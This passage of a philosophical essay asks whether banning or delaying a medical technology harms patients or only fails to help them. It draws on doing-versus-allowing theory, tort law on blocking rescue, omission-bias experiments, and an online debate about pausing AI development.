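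These two meanings can give different answers. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to spare him tomorrow's beating if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. In another example, an addict's regular dealer refuses to sell him drugs for the usual price and will supply them only if he beats somebody up. The dealer would normally sell him the drugs, though morality doesn't require it. Nozick thought this was also a threat. He suggested that when the normal course and the morally expected course differ, the relevant one may be whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers.

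Nozick was not defining harm, but his suggestion would favour Ana. If new medicines normally reach patients, she prefers that course, so her default is 70 even if nobody owes her the technology. Ben's is 95 for the same reason. But when applied to harm, the rule counts too much as harm. Suppose a burglar takes £100 from your desk every week, and this week you lock the door. He normally gets the money, and he prefers that to the course morality requires, so by Nozick's rule you have harmed him by £100. Most people would say he had no claim to the money and the normal course shouldn't be the default.

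This is a reason to set the default only by what people are owed, which philosophers call a moralised baseline. It gives sensible results for the burglar, the slave and Bob's prepaid golf clubs. If Ana has a right to the technology, her default is 70, and if she doesn't, it may be 20.

But a moralised baseline may make the argument against the ban circular. Immerman had the same worry about comparing a ban with what a decent government would have done. A critic who sets Ana's default at 70 because the state owes it to her not to withhold the technology has already assumed that withholding it wrongs her. A supporter of the ban can argue just as circularly, by assuming that the state owes Ana nothing and concluding that the ban didn't harm her.

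One reply is that the default needn't be moral. Richens and colleagues use theirs only as a point of comparison, and say the default action may itself be harmful compared with something else. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* raises the objection of a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug and causes a rare allergic reaction. If the recommended drug is the default, he did no harm, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues answer that we should compare the drug with no treatment, even though prescribing it was right. This avoids the circle, but the critic of the ban then has more to prove. If Ana's 70 is only a prediction or a custom, he still has to explain why it is wrong to leave her below it.

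A better reply is that what people are owed can rest on something other than harm. Bob is entitled to the golf clubs because he paid for them, and we can establish that without knowing whether withholding them would harm him. His payment also explains why the clerk acts wrongly. How much Bob is harmed still matters if the shop has to compensate him or can serve only one of two customers. This reply isn't circular, but it means that harm explains less than people usually expect.

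Ana hasn't paid for the technology, and nobody has promised it to her, so a critic who uses a moralised baseline must base her claim on something else. He could argue that a patient is entitled to whatever others are willing to give her, and that the state may not stop them without a strong reason. That argument isn't circular, because it doesn't assume that the ban harms her, and it doesn't require anyone to build the technology for her. But it assumes a moral difference between refusing to help Ana and stopping the people who would have helped her.

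## Separate declining to help from blocking help

Refusing to help Ana and stopping the people who would have helped her both leave her at 20 instead of 70. Philosophers start from the more general distinction between doing and allowing harm to explain why the two might still differ morally.

James Rachels tested the distinction between killing and letting die in 1975 with two cases that differ only in that respect. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

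The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Frances Kamm asks what we could permissibly do to each man if it would bring the boy back to life. She thinks we could kill Smith but not Jones, so the cases may not be morally equal. Warren Quinn argues that they could be equally bad without threatening the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because it concerns how much it takes to justify an act. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, but when they have none, their break-in is at least as bad as his. Likewise, Quinn thinks doing harm requires much stronger justification than allowing it, though a murder and a malicious failure to rescue may be equally wicked.

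Quinn's version is the relevant one for Ana because governments usually have some reason for banning a technology, and the dispute is over how strong that reason has to be.

The line between doing and allowing harm doesn't depend on intention, since a careless driver kills people without meaning to. It doesn't depend on whether anyone moved, either. In Philippa Foot's example, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and in Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor lets a starving child die by telephoning her attorney to cancel a payment. So the fact that the state passed a law isn't enough to show that it did harm rather than allowed it.

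Another proposal is to ask whether the outcome would have happened if the agent had never existed. If the only scientist able to build the technology had never been born, Ana would still be ill, so the scientist who takes another job only allows her illness. But this test fails in other cases. Shelly Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. Without the king, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so the test implies that the king does more than let him starve, which is wrong. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death when a colleague would otherwise have done the same. The test implies that Franz only allowed the death, though he plainly killed the man.

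In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) looked at how the agent relates to the events that lead to harm. To allow something, in the sense that matters here, is to refrain from preventing a sequence of events already under way. She thought there was something wrong with us for letting people in poor countries starve, but that it would be nonsense to equate this with sending them poisoned food. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* gives her fuller list of relations to a harmful sequence: starting it, sustaining it, enabling it and refraining from preventing it.

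The ban doesn't fit any category on this list very well. The state didn't start Ana's disease or keep it going. It also didn't simply forbear to prevent the disease, because the laboratory, not the state, was about to do that. "Enabling" is closest, but Foot explained enabling as removing an obstacle that holds events back, like pulling out a plug so that water drains. When the state passed the ban, nothing was yet holding the disease back.

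### Stopping the rescuer

Matthew Hanser argued in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that the division into killing and letting die is too simple, and that preventing people from being saved is a third category.

Suppose a man is drowning near a pier. If you pushed him in, you killed him, and if you only watch when you could throw him a rope, you let him die. But suppose you hold down the lifeguard who is about to dive in. You haven't touched the drowning man, and he was in danger before you arrived, but you have done more than fail to save him, because he would have lived if you hadn't interfered.

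This is blocking aid, which means stopping a third party from giving help that they were able and willing to give. If the lifeguard could never have reached the man in time, you blocked an attempt at rescue but no actual aid. Whether Ana's case counts as blocking aid depends on whether the technology would have worked and reached her, which requires the same forecast as the counterfactual account.

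Willingness is harder to judge, because people can talk each other out of helping. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the case of someone who comments on a grant application that would have succeeded without their input. A referee who honestly advises against a grant hasn't blocked a willing funder, because she has given the funder a reason to be unwilling and left him to decide. If she lies about the laboratory's results, it seems much fairer to say that she blocked the money, since the funder would have paid if he had known the truth. The scientists who called for a halt to embryo editing in *Nature* and *Science* were giving advice. A state that threatens researchers with prison is blocking them, since they are still as willing to do the work as they were before.

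Foot's later essay *Killing and Letting Die* distinguishes rights to noninterference from rights to goods or services. If Ana complained that the scientist had taken another job, she would be claiming a right to the scientist's services, which few people think she has. When she complains about the state, she needs to claim only that it should not interfere with people who have already chosen to help her.

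### Who provided the help, and whether it was finished

Jeff McMahan considered the closely related problem of how to classify someone who takes away help that has already begun. A doctor who switches off a patient's respirator is often thought to let the patient die, but an enemy who sneaks into the hospital and presses the same switch kills him.

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) explains such cases by who provided the aid and what state it was in. On his account, someone who removes aid that another person provided does more than stop helping. Removing one's own aid counts as killing if the aid was operative, complete and self-sustaining, but as letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the provider to be effective.

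McMahan illustrates this with a Dutch boy who puts his finger in a leaking dike. After many hours he gets bored and hungry and goes home, and the town floods. The boy lets the townspeople die, because his protection lasted only while he kept providing it. In another example, a worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then comes back a year later and removes the seal. He kills the people who drink the water, because the seal, though his own work, would have held without any further effort from him.

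Some cases between declining to help and blocking help are harder to classify. A firefighter puts a self-standing net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, then sees two other people jump and moves the net to catch them. The net would have stayed up without him, but he had provided it and it hadn't caught anyone yet, so McMahan thinks he lets the first person die. If an enemy of that person had moved the net, the enemy would have killed him.

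McMahan had doubts about how much this distinction matters. He described his aims in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* as partly sceptical, and suggested that as the distinction becomes clearer, the intuitions behind it may seem less well grounded than one would wish. He found it hard to believe that how someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome. If one scientist's retirement led to a thousand deaths and a ban on some minor device led to one, anybody who shares McMahan's doubt could still use his criteria to describe the two acts, but would probably worry more about the retirement.

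### Four ways to withhold a technology

These criteria separate acts that all leave Ana at 20.

| Act | Who was providing the help | Complete and working by itself? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher retires | The researcher | No, it needed her future work | Declines to help |
| A funder refuses a grant | The laboratory, which needed the funder's money | No | Declines to help |
| A company stops its own project | The company | No | Withdraws its own unfinished help, which counts as allowing |
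| A state forbids everyone's project | The laboratories | No | Blocks aid |

The ban counts as blocking help because the state stops help that was coming from somebody else. The state therefore can't say that it only withdrew its own help. Because the technology was still unfinished, the ban is more like holding down a lifeguard who hasn't yet reached the swimmer than switching off a stranger's respirator, which is already keeping the patient alive.

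The details can change which row an act belongs in. A company that abandons its project only stops helping, as does a state that closes its own laboratory. But if the company then uses its patent to keep a willing rival from finishing the work, it blocks help, even if it has a legal right to do so. Many policies combine the two. A government might cut public funding for a technology and also ban private work on it, in which case only the ban blocks help.

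It also matters how a technology works once people have it. Suppose Ana is already at 70 because of either an implant that runs by itself or a monthly injection, and would lose 50 points without it. If officials take out the implant, they remove help that was complete, working and not theirs, and if she dies they have killed her. If they forbid the injections, they block doses that the manufacturer was willing to supply. If the manufacturer stops making the drug, it withdraws help that always depended on the company's ongoing work.

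Declining to help can still be wrong. A researcher who promises patients to finish a trial and then leaves may wrong them badly, just as a parent who doesn't feed a child does. But a complaint about declining to help has to rest on a duty to help, which a complaint about a ban doesn't require.

### Whether blocking a rescue causes the death

The historical and noncomparative accounts both left open whether the ban was a cause of Ana's condition, as her disease certainly was.

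The ban prevented the laboratory from finishing its work, and the finished work would have prevented Ana's decline. Philosophers call this structure double prevention. In an example from Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical process runs from his shot to the explosion. Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Billy is a cause of the bombing only in the first sense.

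On Hall's view, Ana's being at 20 depends on the ban, but the ban didn't produce it. So anyone who wants to clear the state must say that only production counts when we ask who harmed her, which is difficult to maintain. Jonathan Schaffer points out in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) that a bullet through the heart kills by cutting off the oxygen that would have kept the brain alive. Pulling a trigger also often works by releasing a catch that was holding back a spring. If removing what prevents a result never counted as causing that result, a gunman wouldn't cause his victim's death.

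A supporter of the ban could answer that the victim's blood was already keeping him alive, while the technology wasn't yet doing anything for Ana. The difference between aid that is already working and aid that is on its way is real, and McMahan's criteria take account of it. But the person holding down the lifeguard also blocks aid that is only on its way, and most people would surely still say he is a cause of the drowning.

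So it is reasonable to count both the ban and the disease as causes of Ana's decline. A critic of the ban who relies on either of those accounts then has the causal premise he needs.

Dependence alone would also make the retired researcher a cause, just as it made the Queen of England a cause of the houseplants' deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a wide sense of "cause", which includes anything causally relevant, from a narrow sense. In the narrow sense, as Bronner (2018) uses it, an agent causes an outcome only if his behaviour counts as doing rather than allowing. We can't use the narrow sense to decide whether the ban did harm or allowed it, because we need to have decided that already. It is easier to establish who was providing the help, and this separates the state from the researcher without any theory of causation.

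### The gun and the surgeon

In 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Readers soon argued online about whether pausing AI development would harm people or only fail to help them.

An opponent of a pause wrote that it would probably gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, similarly argues for speeding up AI largely because he expects it to benefit people alive today, including through faster medical progress.

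A critic in the discussion objected to the word "harm". He argued that you would sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before discovering your cure or a government agency that turned down the grant. The opponent of a pause replied that if someone held a gun to a surgeon's head and stopped him from saving your life, that person would have harmed you, and so would a government that used force to stop companies from speeding up medicine. He agreed that someone who chooses not to work on medicine is in a different position.

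The critic accepted that the gunman harms the patient but denied that force is what makes it a harm. A surgeon who walks out mid-operation also harms the patient, without forcing anyone. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but, in the critic's view, not the people whom the scientist's discoveries would have helped.

The critic is right that people can do harm without force. The surgeon who walks out has taken on the patient and cut him open, and either fact could explain why leaving him is worse than never operating. But this only shows that there is more than one way to harm a patient, not that the gunman's interference is irrelevant. The critic's example of forced retirement also supports him less than it seems to. He compares a scientist who is forced to retire with one who retires by choice, but the first was still willing to do the work, so the person who forced him out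 blocked aid.

The surgeon comparison is limited because it makes the rescue nearly certain. The surgeon is trained, the patient is on the table and the operation is known to work. Suppose the gunman instead stops a medical student from attending the course where she would have learned the operation, and a patient dies ten years later. He has still interfered with her plans, but it is much harder to say that the patient would have lived. Real research is usually closer to the student's case. The surgeon comparison fits the delayed-cure case well only because that case stipulates that the technology would have succeeded.

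Later in the discussion, the critic granted that a person who dies suffers a harm, but said that the disease is responsible for it, not the people who slowed the research.

One argument was that patients have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for it. That is a good answer to a patient who complains about the scientist, but Ana is complaining about the state. A hungry man has no right to your sandwich, but if you offer it to him and a passer-by knocks it to the ground, he can still complain about the passer-by.

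The critic also said that most people, if asked what killed a sick person, would name the disease and not whoever had recently slowed down science. They probably would, because that question asks for the medical cause. Similarly, if you asked what killed the drowning man, the answer would be water. To find out whether anyone was also responsible, you would have to ask about the person on the pier who was holding down the lifeguard.

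He added that it would be wrong to take revenge on someone who had forced a scientist into early retirement. But most people think it would also be wrong to take revenge on a careless driver, and careless drivers certainly harm people.

His remaining complaint was that calling a regulation harmful raises the burden of proof for justifying it. He thought it fairer to say that the regulation has a "cost", the word he believed Bostrom had been careful to use. This is a sensible precaution when nobody has yet shown that the help would have arrived or that giving it was permissible. But a funder's refusal and a state's ban may leave Ana the same 50 points worse off, and calling both "costs" hides the difference between them. It is more informative to say that the state blocked aid that the laboratory was willing to give, and this doesn't assume that the state was wrong.

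### What patients could sue for

The critic is right about lawsuits against the scientist and the funder. The common law that the United States inherited from England imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential 1965 summary of American law on civil wrongs, states in section 314 that knowing someone needs your help does not by itself oblige you to give it. The rule has exceptions, including for people in special relationships, which is why the patient can sue the surgeon who walks out.

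However, the *Restatement* has separate rules for blocking aid. Under section 326, a person who intentionally prevents a third party from giving someone aid needed to prevent physical harm is subject to liability for the harm that results from the lack of that aid. Section 327 extends this to a person who negligently prevents the aid while knowing, or having reason to know, that a third party is giving it or is ready to. You may therefore be free to ignore a drowning man but liable if you stop a lifeguard from saving him. These sections also treat a person who blocks aid as able to cause physical harm, even though the danger came from somewhere else.

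In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a California appeals court applied this reasoning to the use of a telephone. A man in a bar was being threatened, and someone ran across the road to another bar and asked the bartender to call the police or let him make the call. The bartender refused both, and the threatened man was shot dead. The court cited section 327 and allowed his son's claim to go to trial. It thought the bartender might be liable for refusing to let somebody else make the call from a telephone in a public part of the bar, but it did not hold that he had to go and help.

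These rules would give Ana a better claim than Ben. Her illness was getting worse, and the technology was going to stop it, so the help might count as necessary to prevent physical harm. Ben was healthy, and the extra 15 points would have been an improvement.

In practice, neither of them could expect to win damages from the American government for a ban. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many wrongs, but not when officials carry out a statute with due care or use their discretion on questions of policy. These exclusions protect the government whether or not it has harmed anyone, so the opponent of a pause was right to say that the lack of a lawsuit doesn't settle the moral question. If we take the law as evidence, its rules for private citizens support the view that blocking a rescue can harm the person in danger.

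### When the state blocks an experimental drug

An American court considered how far these rules extend to medicine in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007). The Abigail Alliance was named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs. It argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first, limited stage of safety testing. The patients wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop preventing willing companies from selling them these drugs, and weren't asking the government to supply or pay for them.

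A panel of three judges sided with the Alliance in 2006, but the full D.C. Circuit later reversed that decision by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, concluded that a right of access to experimental drugs was not deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. The Alliance had relied partly on section 326. Griffith answered that it covers *necessary* aid, and nobody had yet shown that these drugs were safe, let alone effective. He didn't think a rule against interfering with rescues could give patients a constitutional right to override the judgement of scientists and doctors, as expressed through the FDA's testing process.

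Judge Judith Rogers, joined by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg, argued in dissent that the majority had described the right too narrowly. In her view, the patients were claiming a right to try to save their own lives, which the common law had long protected through self-defence, necessity and the rules against interfering with rescue. The government might still be able to justify its restrictions, but it would need a very strong reason.

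The judges mainly disagreed about the Constitution, and a person can lack a constitutional right to a drug and still be harmed by a ban on it. But their disagreement about section 326 applies directly to withheld technology. The majority objected that the drugs hadn't been shown to be aid, and didn't deny that the FDA was stopping willing sellers. In the delayed-cure case, we know that the technology would have helped Ana, so we can't give Griffith's answer. A real legislature will rarely know this about an unfinished technology.

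The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008. Ten years later, Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening illnesses seek, without FDA permission, drugs that have completed the first stage of trials. The act removed one way of blocking help, but companies can still decline to provide the drugs.

### When the help endangers someone else

Blocking aid can also be the right thing to do, even when the aid would certainly work. A case in Foot's 1967 paper helps to explain why. Five patients in a hospital will die unless the staff make a particular gas. Making it will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom they can't move. Foot thinks it would be wrong for the hospital to make the gas.

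The numbers alone can't explain this, as Foot shows by comparing the gas case with a shortage of medicine. One patient needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Foot thinks the doctors may give it to the five. In both cases five people live and one dies, and nobody wants the one to die. But doctors who give the drug to the five only fail to help the one patient, whereas doctors who used the gas would kill him. Foot thinks the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. She adds that the gassed patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued the hospital.

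*Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) mentions an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance that doing harm has. If they are right, the hospital can't cancel the wrong of actively killing one patient by objecting that it would also be actively saving five.

Suppose we add to Foot's story a safety officer who locks the room where the staff are about to make the gas, and the five patients die. He has blocked aid, since the staff were able and willing to save them. On the counterfactual account he has also harmed all five, because each would otherwise have lived. Yet if the hospital wasn't allowed to make the gas, he seems justified in stopping it. The patients could reasonably demand that nobody interfere with their rescue only if it were permissible, so they can't demand that everyone stand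 aside while the staff kill someone to save them.

The gunman who threatens the surgeon has no such justification, because the operation endangers nobody else. The same is true of the state in the delayed-cure case, as long as the technology is safe for other people. Someone who defends the ban as a way to protect others has to show that the technology endangers them.

In Foot's case the fumes are certain to kill. If they had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing the patient, it would be hard to defend letting five people die to spare him that risk. We let ambulances speed through towns, although every journey slightly endangers pedestrians. The safety officer must also block no more than necessary. If the staff could move the patient to another ward by Friday, the officer would be justified in locking the room until then, but not permanently.

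The two sides of the online argument about AI agreed more on this point than on the word "harm". The opponent of a pause said that anyone who prevented his cancer cure would have harmed him. Another reader agreed, provided that developing the cure didn't have serious bad effects on others, and said the whole debate about AI was about that condition. The opponent admitted that his case for speeding up AI depended largely on the risk being low.

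## Check whether the wording drives the intuition

Much of the argument so far depends on people's reactions to short hypothetical cases. Critics of the counterfactual account expect readers to agree that Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, and the case against the ban relies on the example of a man who holds down a lifeguard. If small changes in wording can reverse these reactions, the reactions are poor evidence about harm.

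Psychologists have tested reactions like these for decades. In some experiments they describe the same facts in different words, and everyone would agree that a person whose judgment changes has made a mistake. In others they change the facts, for instance by having one person act and another do nothing. People who judge those cases differently may be confused, or they may have noticed a real moral difference.

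### The same facts in different words

A doctor can say that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients or that 400 of them die. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral choices, with 49,564 participants. Where each participant saw only one wording, the two groups' answers differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50). The difference fell to a small but nonzero 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish results that show an effect.

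"The ban takes 50 points from Ana" and "the technology would give Ana 50 points" describe the same gap between 20 and 70. The first wording suggests that she starts at 70, and the second that she starts at 20. Anyone who finds only the first sentence alarming has probably adopted a baseline without noticing.

In one scenario from a 2002 paper by Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron, an official wants to break the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next donated liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Both options leave the man equally far behind, but participants tended to think that lowering his score was worse. Across eight scenarios and 54 online participants, the preference for indirect harm had an effect size of d = 0.70.

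Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the scenarios in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*. In the liver scenario, the effect was 0.55 among 46 students in Hong Kong and 0.24 among 314 Americans recruited online. A government could similarly delay Ana's technology by moving its application down the queue or by moving every other application up. She would wait just as long either way, so it is hard to see how only one of these could harm her.

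The other scenario is less clearly about wording. A zookeeper can stop a parasite by poisoning the animals it breeds in, or by poisoning the parasite with something that also kills those animals. Five species die out in either case, but in the second he doesn't need their deaths to stop the parasite. Many philosophers think that difference matters, so a participant who preferred the second option was not necessarily misled by the wording.

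### Acting and doing nothing

The best-known experiments on acts and omissions are in Spranca, Minsk and Baron's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991). They told 57 students about John, a club tennis player due to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's house dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Both times, Ivan gets a stomach ache, as John wanted.

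Of the 57 students, 37 (65 per cent) rated John's silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and one rated it as more immoral. In a story about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, 39 rated saying nothing as less immoral than lying. The students saw the endings side by side and wrote down their reasons, so their ratings weren't snap reactions.

The students who rated John's recommendation as worse than his silence may have assumed that a man who speaks up wants the harm more. To check, Spranca and colleagues had another 36 students read a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of the 33 who thought John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still rated the recommendation as worse, and none rated the silence as worse.

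A later experiment with 27 students tests something much closer to blocking aid. In its story, an angry man wants his neighbour's parked car to roll down a hill. He can push it or, if its brakes are already failing, either remove a rock from its path or decline to put one there. Eighteen students thought removing the rock was worse than not placing one, while only nine thought pushing the car was worse than removing the rock. That fits the view that stopping a rescue is more like doing harm than like declining to help, though the sample is small and nobody in the story was offering the rock as help.

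*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so they can't have drawn the distinction just because they saw both. Participants who read about the harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, with d = 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story.

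A drawback of the new design was that participants also thought the actors, especially the witness (d = 0.58), intended the harm more when they acted, so some of the moral gap may come from beliefs about motive. The causation question was also weak, because it asked whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect Ivan.

Many people feel that acting is worse than doing nothing, but few will accept a worse outcome to avoid acting. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average bias against acting of 0.45, on a scale much like Cohen's d. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, and some tests suggested publication bias. The bias was stronger in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions. Spranca and colleagues had found something similar when 48 participants rated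 two options for a patient. Treatment carried a 15 per cent chance of brain damage, and doing nothing carried a 20 per cent chance. Only 13 per cent of the comparisons favoured doing nothing.

These results also affect the argument about causes. In the tennis story, 22 of the 26 students who excused John's silence and answered clearly justified their ratings by saying that he played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache. They may have judged the causes first and the morality afterwards, or the other way round. If people call the ban a cause of Ana's decline *because* they disapprove of it, they can't use that causal claim to show that the ban was wrong.

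None of these experiments asked whether a person who misses a benefit has been harmed. Participants rated how immoral someone was, or chose between options. *The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) comes closer, reporting that people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote from someone already poisoned. But that victim is dying, like Ana, and the comparison includes no one like Ben. A direct test would give people Ben's figures and ask whether the ban harmed him, telling some that it "kept him at 80" and others that it "cost him 15 points".

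### Vaccines that can kill

With vaccination, both the act and the omission can lead to death, and the numbers are easy to compare. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students stated the highest death rate from side effects that a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, yet 23 per cent of the students would tolerate no deaths and 57 per cent gave a figure between 1 and 8. Only 9 per cent answered 9 or 10.

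The answers changed when the students learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, and 47 per cent now accepted the maximum of 9. Ritov and Baron treat the original reluctance as a bias, but the counterfactual account predicts this kind of change. In the original story, the vaccine kills some children who would have lived, so it harms them. In the revised story, every child it kills would have died anyway, so on that account it harms nobody overall. Someone who gives extra weight to harm therefore has a reason to answer the two stories differently.

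People's answers about their own children are harder to defend. Ritov and Baron tested 28 students and excluded four for misunderstanding the task. The highest vaccine death rate the rest would accept averaged about 5.5 in 10,000 for vaccinating their own child and 5.8 for supporting a compulsory law. A law may sacrifice one child for another, but a parent who refuses a vaccine with a death risk of 6 in 10,000, when the disease carries a risk of 10 in 10,000, leaves the same child in more danger. One student, who would feel more responsible for a death from the vaccine, admitted that this "sounds strange".

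Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003) challenged this line of research. According to Jamison and colleagues, critics thought that asking people whether they would vaccinate would be simpler and more accurate than making them trade one probability against another. Some people may also refuse to consider any option that could kill a child. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

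A state that bans Ana's technology for fear of killing her may be making the same mistake as the reluctant parent, if the technology could endanger only her. If it could kill bystanders, the state is choosing between different people, and the parent's case is no longer a good guide.

### Preferring inaction and preferring things as they are

Doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, so a preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated the two with stories in which things change unless somebody acts. They asked 20 students to rank how bad four investors would feel when they learned that they could have been $1,200 better off.

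| Investor | What he did | Average rank (1 = feels worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | Did nothing and kept his shares | 3.35 |
| Frank | Let his manager switch his shares | 2.20 |
| George | Switched his shares himself | 2.05 |
| Henry | Objected to a switch and kept his shares | 1.40 |

Henry ranked as feeling worst even though he kept what he had, apparently because he had to act to keep it. Across five such stories, 14 students mostly ranked the person who acted to prevent a change as feeling worse than the person who let it happen, and four mostly did the opposite.

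Ritov and Baron had another 50 students choose between options such as two kinds of student loan, varying which option was already in place and which would result if the student did nothing. When varying the result of inaction changed a student's choice, the choice moved towards inaction 72 per cent of the time. When varying the existing option changed a student's choice, the choice moved towards the status quo only 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Students did prefer the status quo (62 per cent) when both options required action.

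The ban resembles Henry's objection because the state acts to keep things as they are. A dislike of harmful action should make people judge the ban harshly, while an attachment to the status quo should make them lenient. But where medical technology needs a licence, officials can keep Ana waiting by not signing a form, and both tendencies should then make people lenient. It is worth asking whether someone who condemns a ban but is not bothered by an unsigned licence has a reason for the difference.

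### Whether the distinction is a bias

Spranca and colleagues call it a bias to judge harmful acts as worse than harmful omissions because they assume, on philosophical grounds, that the difference is morally irrelevant when intentions, knowledge and outcomes are equal. Their experiments don't show that this assumption is true. If researchers found that people blame a thief more when he comes from another town, we would call it a bias because we already think his home town is irrelevant. People who think it matters whether John recommended the food or said nothing while his opponent ordered it would read the tennis results as evidence that most students judged the case correctly.

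Ritov and Baron defend the assumption by arguing that philosophers who support the distinction appeal to intuitions about cases, and those intuitions are what is in doubt. They add that if you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population, each member of that population would prefer you to kill the 5, because that halves his own risk of dying. This is a serious argument, but it is a philosophical one, and it works only while nobody knows who will be in which group.

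The tennis story is also an odd test of the distinction as Warren Quinn understood it. He was concerned with how much it takes to justify an act, and John has no justification in either ending. A student could rate the two endings as equally immoral and still think that a state needs a stronger reason to ban a cure than to refuse to fund one.

### Running the change in reverse

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to the view that the present level is about as good as any nearby one, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Unless she can explain why the present level is so good, we have reason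 to suspect that she prefers it only because it is the present one.

If a supporter of the ban thinks people would be worse off overall with the new technology, we can ask him whether people would be better off without an existing treatment that does about as much good. If he says no, he has to explain why medicine should stop where it happens to be now. He may have an answer, such as that doctors have used the old treatment safely for thirty years.

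A more pointed question is whether he would take the technology away once it had arrived. Ana would then fall to 20 and Ben to 80, the same levels as under the ban. Many people who could accept delaying the technology for a year would be horrified at taking it away for a year.

The supporter can reply that the two directions differ morally. A withdrawal takes something from people who have it and may have planned their lives around it, so Ben's loss is a harm on the historical account. The state might also have to remove help that is already complete and working, such as an implant. And by the time of the withdrawal, a year of use would have shown that the technology is safe, which nobody knew when the ban passed.

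This is a good reply if he defended the ban on grounds of harm, but a poor one if he argued that a world with the technology would be worse. Bostrom and Ord's test is for judgments about overall consequences, so someone who thinks it matters how an outcome comes about can treat the two directions differently without bias. The reply also helps him less in Ana's case than in Ben's, because Ana gets worse in both directions. If the ban is one of the causes of her decline, the historical account counts both directions as harming her.

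Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, avoids part of the reply. Suppose an infection is about to lower Ben from 80 to 65, and the state permits the technology because its 15 points will keep him at 80. Later the infection dies out, and Ben is about to rise to 95. Should the state now withdraw the technology to hold him at 80? Ben has never been above 80, so the supporter can't object that withdrawing it would leave Ben worse off than before. If the supporter would still let Ben keep the technology, he has a strong reason to think that permitting it would have been good even without the infection. He could answer that the state would be taking away something Ben already uses, but that objection is only to the withdrawal and doesn't show that Ben is better off at 80.

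The supporter can also check his reasons by changing when the state acts. Suppose the laboratory finishes its work on Monday night, and the state locks up the only supply on Tuesday morning. Nobody has used the technology or come to rely on it, and nobody has learned anything new about its safety. If he would have banned the work on Monday but thinks it monstrous to lock up the supply on Tuesday, his reason for treating the two cases differently can't be that people lose something they had, that they relied on it, or that the evidence has improved.

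## Measure what a delay costs and whom

People who agree on a baseline can still disagree about how large the loss is. For a deadly disease, a rough estimate is

expected deaths = deaths per year × years of delay × probability that the technology works and reaches people.

Savulescu counted 100,000 deaths for each year of delay in curing the disease he imagined, which is correct if the cure is certain to work and to reach every patient. The table starts from his figure and adds less generous assumptions one at a time, using invented numbers.

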